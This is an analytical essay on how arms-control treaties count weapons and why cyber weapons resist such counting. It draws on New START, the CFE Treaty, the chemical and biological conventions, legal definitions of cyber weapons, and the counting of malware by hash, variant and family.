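# What counts as one cyber weapon: the search for a unit that arms control could limit

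## What a numerical arms limit needs in order to count

In arms control, states agree to restrict the weapons they build, keep or use. Some of the best-known agreements limit how many missiles or tanks each side may keep. No agreement has set a numerical limit on cyber weapons, loosely the software and techniques with which states break into, disrupt or damage computer systems. One obstacle is that a treaty permitting fifty of something has to define what counts as one, and states have never agreed on what counts as one cyber weapon. Rules for artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty when they refer to "a model" or "a dangerous capability".

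Real treaties mix numerical caps, bans, rules of conduct and export licences, but only a cap cannot work without a count. A cap allows a weapon but limits its quantity. A ban sets the permitted quantity at zero, so an inspector who finds even one weapon has found a breach. A rule of conduct restricts behaviour, not possession, as when states promise not to attack hospitals. An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad, and officials can grant one without knowing how many of the goods exist.

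A treaty's unit of count is the kind of thing it limits to a stated number. A counting rule is the agreed convention for turning what a state possesses into a number. Negotiators who write such rules face two questions, and much of the confusion about cyber weapons comes from conflating them. The qualification question is whether a given thing belongs to the limited kind, such as whether a tank in a museum counts as a tank. The counting question is whether things that belong to that kind are one item or several, such as whether a missile with three warheads is one weapon or three.

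### New START as the model case

New START is the fullest worked example of a numerical arms limit. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It covered their long-range nuclear forces: intercontinental missiles on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers.

Article II set three limits for each country: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. (A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube from which a missile flies.) The treaty therefore used several units of count, and a single deployed missile in a silo counted toward all three limits: the missile toward the 700, its warheads toward the 1,550, and the silo toward the 800. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains that the third limit was meant to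 stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers and bombers that it could use to break out of the treaty suddenly.

The counting rules are in Article III. The number of warheads on a missile is the number of re-entry vehicles mounted on it. Each re-entry vehicle is a cone that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Two missiles of the same type can therefore add different numbers to the total, and the number for one missile can change over the years.

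The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes how the parties checked each other's figures. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and choose one missile (or three bombers) to examine. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors never counted the whole arsenal, but because they chose at random, an extra warhead anywhere carried some risk of discovery. Conventional warheads on these missiles also counted toward the nuclear limit, which made the total slightly inaccurate but meant that inspectors did not have to tell the two kinds apart.

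The rule for bombers was different. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry as many as 16 to 20 nuclear weapons.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension its text allowed. Russia had suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the central limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement laid out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations on a successor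 in any format. The treaty is still the best example to study, because its rules are public and two hostile nuclear powers counted by them for years.

### Why a bomber was one warhead

Neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside a bomber would find none. The parties therefore needed what the Congressional Research Service calls "an arbitrary number", and they agreed to count one weapon per bomber, regardless of how many it can carry.

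Hans M. Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2010, called this a "fake" counting rule. He said American officials had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not accept inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Kristensen estimated that the United States then deployed about 2,100 strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600. Under the new rule, these counted as 1,650 and 1,740, so the combined total fell by about 1,310 without either country dismantling a warhead. Kristensen asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, it could not be 10 or 12.

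Counting each bomber as one warhead worked as a rule, although one is an indefensible estimate of a bomber's firepower. An American and a Russian officer looking at the same airfield would arrive at the same figure, and each bomber still used up one of the 700 places for missiles and aircraft. But the rule distorted incentives. A warhead on a missile took one of the 1,550 places for warheads, while a bomber's second and later weapons took none, so the treaty gave neither side a reason to cut its bomber weapons.

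Earlier treaties used other conventions. Under the 1991 agreement now known as START I, the United States and the Soviet Union assigned each missile a set number of warheads instead of counting those it carried. In the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, each deployed missile and its launcher are "counted as one unit", and all missiles of a given type are assigned the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. The American Trident II submarine missile was listed at eight. U.S. Department of State data for January 2009 therefore show 336 Trident II missiles and 2,688 warheads, although the Arms Control Association noted that most of the missiles, if not all, carried fewer than eight by then.

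For a new type of missile, the attributed number was the most re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with. A state might rehearse the release of ten warheads while releasing only three, so the rule counted release manoeuvres performed empty as well as the re-entry vehicles released. For certain new types, the number also could not be lower than 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the load it can send toward a target) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. Such a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 150 kilograms would count as at least five warheads, because 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3.

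The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START I and New START, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define them. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia excluded them because they were not on the aircraft.

A hypothetical force illustrates the differences. It has ten Trident II missiles with four warheads each, and five American bombers that each have twenty nuclear cruise missiles stored in a bunker at their base.

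| Counting rule | Missile warheads | Bomber warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 10 × 8 = 80 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 130 |
| Moscow Treaty, American method | 10 × 4 = 40 | 5 × 20 = 100 | 140 |
| Moscow Treaty, Russian method | 10 × 4 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New START | 10 × 4 = 40 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 45 |

The force is the same in every row, so a unit of count can be a fairly crude convention. It does not have to measure destructive power.

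Some limits cap a measured quantity rather than a number of items. START I also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons. A limit on total weight doesn't require the parties to define what counts as one item.

### What one tank is

Missiles mostly raise the question of how to count weapons. The treaty that NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in Paris in November 1990 is a better model for deciding which weapons qualify. It allowed each of the two groups 20,000 battle tanks in Europe, so its drafters had to distinguish tanks from other armoured vehicles, which they did largely by weight and size. The official British text, HMSO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs "at least 16.5 metric tonnes unladen weight" and carries a "360-degree traverse gun of at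 least 75 millimetres calibre". Wheeled vehicles entering service also count if they meet the other criteria.

"Unladen" weight is defined to exclude fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour, so a state could not bring a tank below the weight threshold by unbolting plates before an inspection. The threshold is still arbitrary. A vehicle of 16.4 tonnes with the same gun is not a battle tank. Unless its job is to carry infantry, it is a "heavy armament combat vehicle" and counts toward a different ceiling. Museum tanks, tanks still being manufactured and tanks used only for research are exempt from the count.

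Each vehicle that qualifies as a tank counts as one. Long-range missiles pose nearly the opposite problem, since everybody recognises one and the dispute is over how many weapons it counts as. New designs can still raise the question of what qualifies. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 Russia accepted that New START would cover its Avangard glide vehicle, which rides on a ballistic missile, but maintained that some of its other new systems met none of the treaty's definitions.

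The European treaty has also fallen into disuse. Russia suspended its implementation on 12 December 2007, and Russian data were no longer available after that (British Ministry of Defence, 2015). Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

### Five tests for a unit

Most of the detailed rules in these treaties address a specific way a count can fail, so they provide five tests for any proposed unit.

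The test of *boundary* is whether the parties can tell where one item stops and the next begins. Some missiles are stored in pieces, so New START counts the first stage as the missile, and a state with ten first stages and thirty upper stages has ten missiles. The parties need to know just as much when an item starts and stops counting. A missile starts to count when it first leaves the factory, a bomber when its airframe first leaves the assembly building, and a silo when its door is first installed and closed. Removing an item from the count takes a procedure. Under START I, an emptied silo still counted as holding a missile and its warheads until its owner dug it out to a depth of eight metres or blew it up to a depth of six. American silos that had stood empty since 2005 therefore stayed in the total.

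*Persistence* means that an observer can recognise the same item later. Without it, inspectors who see ten missiles at one base in March and ten at another in June cannot tell whether the state has ten missiles or twenty. New START gave each missile a unique identifier, usually the factory serial number, and listed it with the missile's location in a shared database. A state was in violation if one of its missiles was found anywhere other than its listed location.

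A limited item must also be *distinguishable* from things that the treaty permits. New START let the United States remove some B-52 bombers from the count by converting them to carry only conventional weapons, provided that the converted aircraft looked different from the nuclear ones and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, flew from separate bases. The European treaty has a category of "look-alikes", vehicles built on the same chassis as a troop carrier but without the heavier gun or room for an infantry squad. The ceilings did not cover these vehicles, but states still had to report them. When permitted and limited items cannot be told apart, negotiators can count both. START I did this with long-range conventional air-launched cruise missiles that nobody could tell from nuclear ones. This remedy is tolerable when there are few harmless look-alikes, but it is hard to see any state accepting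 it if they vastly outnumber the weapons.

A numerical limit also requires *identification before use*. A cap applies to weapons at rest, so the parties must be able to find and recognise them in that state. Satellites can photograph a silo, and inspectors can count the cones on a missile that has not been launched. START I's attribution rule relied on test flights. If a weapon became recognisable only in an attack, the parties could record attacks, but they could not count the stockpile or enforce a ceiling on it.

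The last test is *comparability*, which means that one item on one side should be worth roughly one item on the other. The Moscow Treaty failed it because the American and Russian totals under the same ceiling counted different things. The equivalence can be very loose, as the bomber rule shows. START I counted bombers more carefully. It attributed ten warheads to most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles and eight to most of their Soviet counterparts, which could carry up to 20 and 16 respectively, so each side's aircraft counted at half their capacity.

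These tests come from treaties about large metal objects that a handful of factories make and satellites can see. Passing them is a matter of degree. They are conditions for a cap that an adversary can check, but states sometimes sign agreements that nobody can check. Washington and Moscow signed the 2002 treaty without a shared definition of a warhead. They had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty before that date.

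### Bans that need no unit

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a ban can do without much of what a numerical limit needs. Many toxic chemicals are dual use, meaning they have both military and civilian uses; chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and was a weapon in the First World War. No list of substances could separate the two uses, so the drafters defined chemical weapons by purpose. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The exception applies only as long as the "types and quantities" a state keeps are consistent with those purposes.

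That definition treats the quantity of a chemical as evidence of what its owner wants it for. A few grams of nerve agent suit a laboratory that tests gas masks, but fifty tonnes do not. Unlike New START, it does not use quantity to set a permitted number of weapons.

The definition also covers the chemicals, the munitions built to release them and the equipment built for use with those munitions, "together or separately". If a treaty capped the number of chemical weapons, the parties would have to decide whether a filled shell counts as one weapon or as two, the chemical and the casing. A ban doesn't require that decision, because the filled shell is a violation either way, as is an empty casing designed to release the chemical.

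The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 likewise does not need to define a single biological weapon. It prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. One flask of bacteria can become a thousand in days, so a limit on the number of flasks would restrict very little.

Purpose-based bans still require deciding what qualifies as a weapon, which is hard because inspectors cannot measure purpose. The chemical convention supplements its general definition with schedules of named chemicals to which verification measures apply, and with physical thresholds such as a production capacity of one tonne a year for certain facilities. The biological convention created no inspectorate. A ban therefore removes the need to count weapons but leaves the parties to argue about intent. It is also an option only for states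 willing to give up the weapon, which is a lot to ask of governments that use it.

### The vocabulary of an intrusion

Outsiders often treat the names of the possible units in cyber conflict as synonyms. An invented example shows how they differ. A military intelligence service wants to be able to stop the pumps at a foreign city's waterworks. Its staff discover that the utility's remote-login software, when given an overlong user name, runs whatever commands follow it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw or feature of a computer system that lets an outsider make it do what it should not. The staff write a short program that takes advantage of the flaw. This is an exploit, a term that also covers techniques typed in by hand. They use it to install a second program on the utility's computers, which hides there and waits for instructions. This is an implant, malicious code placed on a particular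 target system and kept there for later use. The part of the implant that will switch off the pumps on command is the payload. Malware is the general word for software written to act on a computer system against its owner's interest, including both the implant and the payload. The staff assembled their tools from a framework, a reusable software platform that colleagues had already used to build tools against a railway and a bank. The operation is the whole planned effort, including the people who studied the waterworks, the servers they rented under false names, the break-in, the months of waiting and the final command.

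Suppose a treaty allowed this service fifty cyber weapons, and an official had to enter a figure for the waterworks. The official could count the operation as one weapon, but if the implant sits on thirty computers, thirty is just as natural. The framework is a single item, but the service also used it against the railway and the bank, so it isn't clear which target to count it under. If a security company used the same exploit to test its clients' defences with their consent, the official would first have to decide whether the exploit is a weapon.

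## Which code is a weapon: definitions by intent, effect and technical features

The official who must report the number of cyber weapons at the waterworks under the treaty cannot start counting until somebody has settled which programs there are weapons. Most of the scholarly writing on cyber weapons is about this question. Scholars disagree about whether the answer should depend on the aim of the people who write or use the code, the harm the code can do, or features that a technician could find in the file.

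### Aim and harm

*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) offers an early definition that still shapes the debate. It defines a cyber weapon as computer code that somebody uses, or that is "designed to be used", with the aim of doing harm or threatening it. The harm may be physical, functional or mental, and it may fall on living beings, structures or systems.

Functional harm is enough, so the payload that would switch off the city's pumps is a weapon even if it breaks nothing. But the code must also be intended to cause harm. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that was meant to copy itself once onto each computer it reached. An error made it copy itself repeatedly until the machines crashed. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, puts the number of affected systems at about 6,000, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris did not intend harm,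 so his program was not a weapon under this definition.

Rid and McBurney also place the tools on a spectrum from generic tools with little destructive potential to specific tools with high potential. Generic tools, such as software that floods a website with requests until it stops responding, work against almost any site and mostly cause embarrassment and inconvenience. Specific tools can wreck machinery, but only in the installation they were built for. In a passage quoted by The Register (2012), Rid says that more destructive potential is "likely to decrease the number of targets", and with it the risk of collateral damage and the political usefulness of the tool. Lin makes a similar argument on technical grounds, saying that because targets differ, an attacker who wants a large effect has to craft a different attack for each type of target. One exception to the pattern is NotPetya, a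 malicious program that spread by itself in 2017, which was indiscriminate and also did serious economic damage.

The best-known legal definition, in the Tallinn Manual, is based on physical results rather than an aim to threaten. A group of international experts wrote the manual for a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. It is not a treaty, but Reinhold and Reuter (2021) call it a "quasi-official point of reference". The first edition, quoted in Brown and Metcalf's *Easier Said Than Done* (2014), defines cyber weapons as means of warfare that are "by design, use, or intended use capable of causing" injury or death to people, or damage to or destruction of objects. The experts left out the destruction of data unless it leads to one of those results or stops a system from working. In the second edition (2017), they agreed that a loss of function counts as damage if it is permanent or needs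 repair, but could not agree on whether milder losses count.

In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) counts the tool behind an attack that stops purification at a water treatment works as a cyber weapon if the plant needs repairs before it can restart, but not if the stoppage is temporary and merely inconvenient. The payload in the invented waterworks only switches off pumps, so it is a weapon under Rid and McBurney's definition but probably not under Boothby's. Boothby's test could give different results in two cities, because whether a sudden stop damages a pump depends on the pump as well as the code.

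Other scholars define cyber weapons much more narrowly or broadly. According to Reinhold and Reuter's survey of the literature, Hatch reserves the term for tools that can cause mass casualties at a single time and place, while Orye and Maennel would also consider effects on the mind, such as confusion and changes in public opinion.

### Too late to govern a stockpile

Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, object that definitions of this sort cannot identify a weapon before it is used. In practice, they argue, people call malware a weapon once somebody has used it in a warlike way. Governments and the parties to an arms limitation treaty have to decide before then whether to allow a tool's manufacture, sale or stockpiling.

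The objection seems unfair if we look only at the wording. Rid and McBurney wrote "designed to be used", the Tallinn experts wrote "by design", and Herr and Rosenzweig quote Rid and McBurney's phrase in a footnote. A missile that has never flown is still a weapon because it was designed as one, and the same can be true of unused code. But defining weapons by design is useful only if an outsider can tell from the code what its designer wanted.

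An outsider can sometimes infer harmful intent from the code itself. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The code compared the industrial controllers it found with a built-in description of the plant's equipment and released its payload only where they matched. It then altered the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, which is hard to explain by any innocent purpose.

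Poison Ivy, a free program for operating a computer remotely, is a much less clear case. Brown and Metcalf describe it as about ten kilobytes of code to which users add modules. Some modules record keystrokes or capture video, and users can write others. An inspector who found the basic program would learn very little about what its owner intended. Lin notes that attackers can update a payload remotely, and that sometimes there is no payload because an intruder does the work by hand. Even plainly destructive code can have a legitimate use. Companies use disk-wiping software when they get rid of old computers, and Herr and Rosenzweig would make an exception for it.

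The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by treating the quantity of a chemical as evidence of its purpose. But software costs nothing to copy, so a thousand copies of a disk-wiping program are no more suspicious than one.

Herr and Rosenzweig's own test is based on what the code contains. Their model divides malware into three components, and they hold that malware becomes a weapon when its payload is "designed to create destructive digital or physical effects". Deleting data counts, even if the victim can restore it from a backup. An exploit without such a payload is not a weapon, which excludes the exploits a security company uses to test its clients' defences. Reinhold and Reuter object that the word "designed" brings back the attacker's aims, which the test's proponents had wanted to avoid, and that the test includes no method for measuring what a payload can do. The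 phrase "designed to be used" answers the objection about timing when somebody has built a payload for one destructive job, but with a general-purpose tool, an outsider may still have to wait to see how it is used.

### Whether code can be a weapon at all

Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, argue that no code is a weapon under the law of armed conflict, whereas the definitions so far assume that at least some is. That law distinguishes means of warfare (weapons and the systems that support them) from methods of warfare (ways of fighting, such as starving a population, that need not involve a weapon). Several duties depend on the distinction. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful.

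1. A weapon is something that people design to injure, kill, damage or destroy. A rock that a soldier grabs in a fight is not a weapon in the legal sense, but a club made for hitting people is.
2. To do this, it needs a damage mechanism, meaning some way of producing the harm. Biller and Schmitt go through the accepted ones: blunt force, penetration, blast and fragments, heat, electricity, electromagnetic waves and sound, radiation, chemicals, and living organisms or their toxins.
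3. All these mechanisms harm the target directly, with no other device or action in between. Biller and Schmitt call this a "terminal effect". They consider other common features and reject them. Biological agents work without transferring energy, and radiation injuries may take years to appear. A mobile phone that sets off a roadside bomb is not a weapon, because it is the bomb that does the harm.
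4. Code never harms anything directly. It is a set of instructions, and the target computer has to interpret them and act. Stuxnet's instructions went to a control system, and that system drove the centrifuges until they broke. When an intruder orders a computer to delete its files, the computer does the deleting.
5. Code is therefore neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, however much destruction follows. A cyber operation can still be a method of warfare, and the usual limits on attacks still apply to it.

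One argument against calling code a weapon is that it resembles a false message from an air traffic controller. In bad weather, the controller tells a pilot with a faulty altimeter that the aircraft is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500, and the aircraft crashes. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

Schmitt was disagreeing with the second Tallinn Manual, which he had edited. All the experts behind it treated malware as a weapon, and Biller and Schmitt acknowledge that most scholarly opinion leans toward treating at least some cyber tools as weapons.

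The argument depends mostly on the claim about terminal effects, which is also its weakest part. The claim generalises from weapons that work without computers. Perhaps those all do their damage directly, but that doesn't show that every weapon has to. Biller and Schmitt anticipate the comparison with a biological virus and reply that a virus damages cells without the body having to do anything. But a virus cannot multiply until the infected cell reads its genes and builds the copies, which is fairly similar to a computer carrying out hostile instructions.

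Boothby had considered the same indirectness six years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. He describes a chain of effects in which an attack changes data in a computer, the change disrupts the service the computer provides, and the disruption harms the people who rely on it. Because attackers exploit the whole chain, he regards the tool as applied to everything along it, including those people.

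Governments have not settled the matter either. A 2018 US Air Force instruction describes cyber capabilities as "neither weapons nor nonlethal weapons", but still requires lawyers to review the relevant ones. The British military has also come to prefer the term "cyber capabilities" in its doctrine. According to Biller and Schmitt, no state has publicly explained why it avoids the word "weapon". Australia's guide to weapons reviews, by contrast, covers devices "whether tangible or intangible". Under the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian systems would be an illegal cyber weapon.

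Even if Biller and Schmitt are right, a treaty could limit code. New START limited empty missile launchers, which harm nobody by themselves, and negotiators can write their own definitions. Their argument does make it doubtful that negotiators could borrow a ready-made definition from the law of war. Rid also came to reject the term, for different reasons. In a 2017 afterword to his book on cyber war, he wrote that the techniques were so varied and changed so fast that comparisons with weapons kept failing, and that everyone should "stop using the hackneyed moniker 'cyber weapons' entirely".

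### What military lawyers have to decide

The American military cannot drop the term "weapon", because its forces may not use a weapon until lawyers have reviewed it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which programs need a review. Brown was the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command from 2010 to 2012, and Metcalf held the equivalent post at the Marine Corps' cyber command. They judge definitions largely by how much review work each would create.

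Brown and Metcalf's main example of a bad rule is a 2011 Air Force instruction that required a legal review of every cyber capability the service was developing, buying or modifying. Read literally, it required a new review whenever a programmer changed a line of code, which might happen many times a day. Brown and Metcalf look for a sensible threshold for review but don't find one. A fixed number, such as five changed lines or one percent of the code, is easy to apply, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. If trivial changes were exempt, a lawyer would still have to decide whether each change qualified.

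This is a version of the counting question, because a reviewer who asks whether a program needs a new review is asking whether it is still the same program that passed the last one.

In other cases there is no program to review. Before the 2008 American election, a young man got into the email account of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, by guessing the answers to her password recovery questions from public information. In 2000, a Queensland man who had been turned down for a job with the local authority used login details he had kept from earlier work to make the sewage system overflow into the town. He needed only access and knowledge of the plant to cause physical damage. For Brown and Metcalf, such cases can count as operations that involve no weapon.

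Brown and Metcalf define a weapon by its "primary purpose", as an object that somebody designed, and then developed or acquired, mainly to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Their example is the folding shovel that soldiers carry. An American soldier in the Korean War killed two enemy soldiers with his after he ran out of ammunition, but the army still buys the shovel for digging, so it isn't a weapon under their definition. Stuxnet is a weapon by this standard, but most of the tools that intruders use are not. The definition is narrower than the Tallinn experts', which they think covers tools that could do damage even if people intend to use them only for spying.

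They admit the "curious result" that a state could cause serious physical harm by computer without using anything that counts as a weapon. They accept this because lawyers also review each operation as a whole, including its target, tools and techniques, and an unlawful attack should fail that review. Biller and Schmitt reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that if code is never a weapon, lawyers need to review only categories of technique, not each new piece of software.

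A tool's primary purpose is a workable standard for a lawyer inside the organisation, who can ask the programmers what the tool is for, but a foreign inspector would have to take the owner's word. The inspector would also have no second review to catch mistakes, since no state is going to show a rival its plans for an operation.

### Whether spying tools are weapons

The same problem is behind a long-running dispute about espionage. Security specialists distinguish three kinds of harm to information: altering it, making it unavailable, and exposing what should be secret. Lin counts tools for all three as cyber weapons, but distinguishes using them to damage a system ("cyberattack") from using them to steal secrets ("cyber exploitation").

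Herr and Rosenzweig disagree, writing that stealing data by computer is "no more the use of a weapon than stealing hard copy files". They would exclude even commercial surveillance software that repressive governments use against dissidents, because it destroys nothing. They think a definition that covered espionage would be too broad to be useful.

The case for including spying tools is mainly technical. Brown and Metcalf explain that spies and saboteurs often use identical techniques, and that an attacker usually has to spy on a system before disrupting it. Someone who controls a computer can copy its files and later erase them. Lin adds that spying and sabotage differ only in the payload, so a victim who discovers an intruder usually can't tell which to expect. At the waterworks, the hidden program that waits for instructions could belong to either a spy or a saboteur.

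Brown and Metcalf take an awkward position on spying tools. They say there is no logical basis for the Air Force's 2011 definition to exclude software "solely intended to provide access" for collecting data, yet their own test of primary purpose also leaves spying tools out. They count this as an advantage because lawyers would not have to examine vital intelligence work. Boothby more openly accepts that a tool that could cause damage is not a weapon while its owner uses it only to gather information, so the same file can become a weapon without any change to it.

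Herr and Rosenzweig seem right about the ordinary meaning of "weapon", since copying a file leaves the original in place. But Lin's point matters more for a treaty that has to be verified, because excluding espionage would permit a large class of tools that inspectors could hardly tell from the limited ones. The negotiators of START I dealt with look-alikes by counting both kinds, but doing that here would put every intelligence service under the ceiling, and Lin observes that most nations spy on one another. The same difficulty already affects published figures. According to press reports in 2013, the United States carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but Brown and Metcalf point out that nobody could tell how many were espionage.

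### An attempt to classify code before use

Reinhold and Reuter's *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model* proposes a way to classify software without knowing its owner's intentions or waiting for an attack. It adapts the procedure used in export licensing, in which a company gives technical documents to a government office and officials compare the product with agreed thresholds. For software, the company would submit documentation, samples of source code or the finished program.

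The officials then assess sixteen parameters. Five cover production and storage, including whether the developers tailored the code to a selected target and whether they tested it in a dedicated facility. Others cover whether the program can lie hidden for a long time before acting, whether a human can steer it, how long a defender would have to react, and what other people could learn from it. The officials answer each with yes, no, partially or unknown.

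Next, the officials group the answers under seven indicators: how the program spreads, how independently it operates, how far people can control or stop it, what supporting infrastructure it needs, how good its methods of breaking in are, what its payload does directly, and what unintended effects it may have. Most parameters count toward more than one indicator. For each indicator, the officials place the program on a range, which for spreading runs from targeted to random.

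Reinhold and Reuter expect law and politics to set the threshold at which the answers make a tool a weapon. No binding threshold exists, so they used an adapted version of the Tallinn definition for their trial. Under this version, a tool is a weapon if it is technically capable of causing injury, death, damage or destruction.

Reinhold and Reuter tried the model on three pieces of malware, Stuxnet, TRITON and Emotet. TRITON, also known as TRISIS, was discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It could manipulate the safety system that is supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. They chose Emotet, first detected in 2014, as a contrasting case. It spread widely through infected email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that Stuxnet and TRITON are cyber weapons and that Emotet is not.

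| Parameter | Stuxnet | TRITON | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design with a long working life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code tailored to a selected target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing in dedicated facilities | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Secure storage to prevent an accidental release | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Kill switch or similar mechanism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to recognise and spare unrelated systems | Yes | Yes | No |

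The trial is a weaker test than it looks. For all three cases, the information came from reports that security companies, a government agency and other analysts published after the incidents. Reinhold and Reuter say they ignored the outcomes and used only technical details that an authority could have had beforehand. But the analysts who wrote the reports knew where the malware had turned up, and that knowledge helped them work out what the code was for. The limits of these sources show in the secure-storage row, which describes the program before use and where the answer for both weapons is "unknown". Reinhold and Reuter also picked cases whose status was already fairly clear, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a validation. They did not include a legitimate security tool, which would have been a harder case.

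Some of the answers involve a lot of judgement. Reinhold and Reuter give Stuxnet a "yes" for a kill switch or similar mechanism, although they note elsewhere in the assessment that it had no dedicated kill switch, only a faulty way of stopping its own spread. They exclude Emotet because it was not tailored to a target and its operators did not steer it by hand. Yet they accept that it "contains the capabilities for causing damage", which seems to be enough under the threshold they adopted.

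An arms control limit based on this model would cover precise tools but not indiscriminate ones, because several of the features it treats as marks of a weapon, such as sparing unrelated systems, are signs of care. Reinhold and Reuter suggest that NotPetya would presumably also fail to qualify, because its makers built it to do as much damage as possible. Yet the Pentagon's example of an illegal cyber weapon is a destructive virus that spreads out of control.

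Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that the model works only where authorities have a legal right to the information. A military service with a secret arsenal has no reason to submit its code, unlike a company that wants an export licence.

Even if the authorities had that right and got every answer correct, they would know which programs are weapons but could not fill in a treaty declaration. Reinhold and Reuter state that their model gives no score, so nobody can compare one assessment with another, and they leave weighted scores to future research. The model also starts from "a given software", so somebody must already have decided where one program ends and the next begins. Stuxnet had at least two attack payloads, one that changed the speed of the centrifuges and an earlier one that closed valves to build up pressure. Reinhold and Reuter assess them together as one case. Analysts of TRITON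 described it as a framework that could deliver other payloads to other types of safety system. An official who was certain that Stuxnet and TRITON are both weapons would still not know whether to declare two weapons, three or more.

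## Counting malware: programs, versions and parts

An official who has to declare Stuxnet and TRITON could start with the four units that malware analysts already use. A file is one exact sequence of data. A variant is a version of a program that differs from its relatives in a way an analyst thinks worth recording, and it may exist as thousands of slightly different files. A family is a group of variants that analysts believe have a common origin. An installed copy is one instance of the program on one machine.

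### Files and copies

Analysts identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a published formula computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 64-character hash for any file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single letter in a file changes its hash. A hash therefore looks like a good substitute for the serial numbers that New START used to track missiles.

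A hash can't identify a program as a serial number would, because a trivial edit changes it. Adding a few meaningless bytes to the end of a malicious program gives the file a new hash but doesn't change what the program does. *Phantomware* (2026) cites several research teams that make variants this way because it leaves the original code untouched. Rewriting the whole program is also cheap. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) found that a commercial AI model could produce data-stealing programs with different structures and identical behaviour for 41 to 73 cents each, although one detection pattern still matched them all.

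File counts are therefore very large. VirusTotal is a website that checks suspicious files with up to 70 antivirus products. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) examined a year of its reports, from December 2020 to December 2021, and found about 235 million different files, most of which at least one product had flagged as malicious. The same data contained about 4,900 malware families with at least a hundred files each.

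The worse problem for a treaty is recognizing a declared weapon after it has been edited. If a state declares fifty hashes and an inspector later finds a file with a different one, the inspector can't tell from the hash whether the file is a hidden weapon or a declared one with a bug fixed. If every edit required a new declaration, the parties would have the same trouble as the Air Force lawyers whose rule required a review of every changed line.

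Counting installed copies avoids this difficulty, because a computer either has the program or does not. But the number of copies depends largely on the victim's network, and one weapon may need many of them. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage tool from 2005 that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. Its makers combined the payload with code that spread it automatically, so that computers throughout a facility would produce the same wrong answers. If only one machine had been infected, an engineer could presumably have found the error by repeating the calculation on another.

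### How alike two programs have to be

Counting malware by family would ignore trivial edits, but somebody has to decide how similar two programs must be to belong to the same family. Some analysts use software to compare the programs' fuzzy hashes, which are similar when the files are similar, but a person still has to choose the cutoff.

The right choice depends on what the grouping is for. Van Liebergen and colleagues wanted groups in which nearly all the files were related, so that an analyst could examine a few and draw conclusions about the rest. They could tolerate one family being spread over several groups. That suits malware analysts, but a treaty that counted those groups would count some weapons several times.

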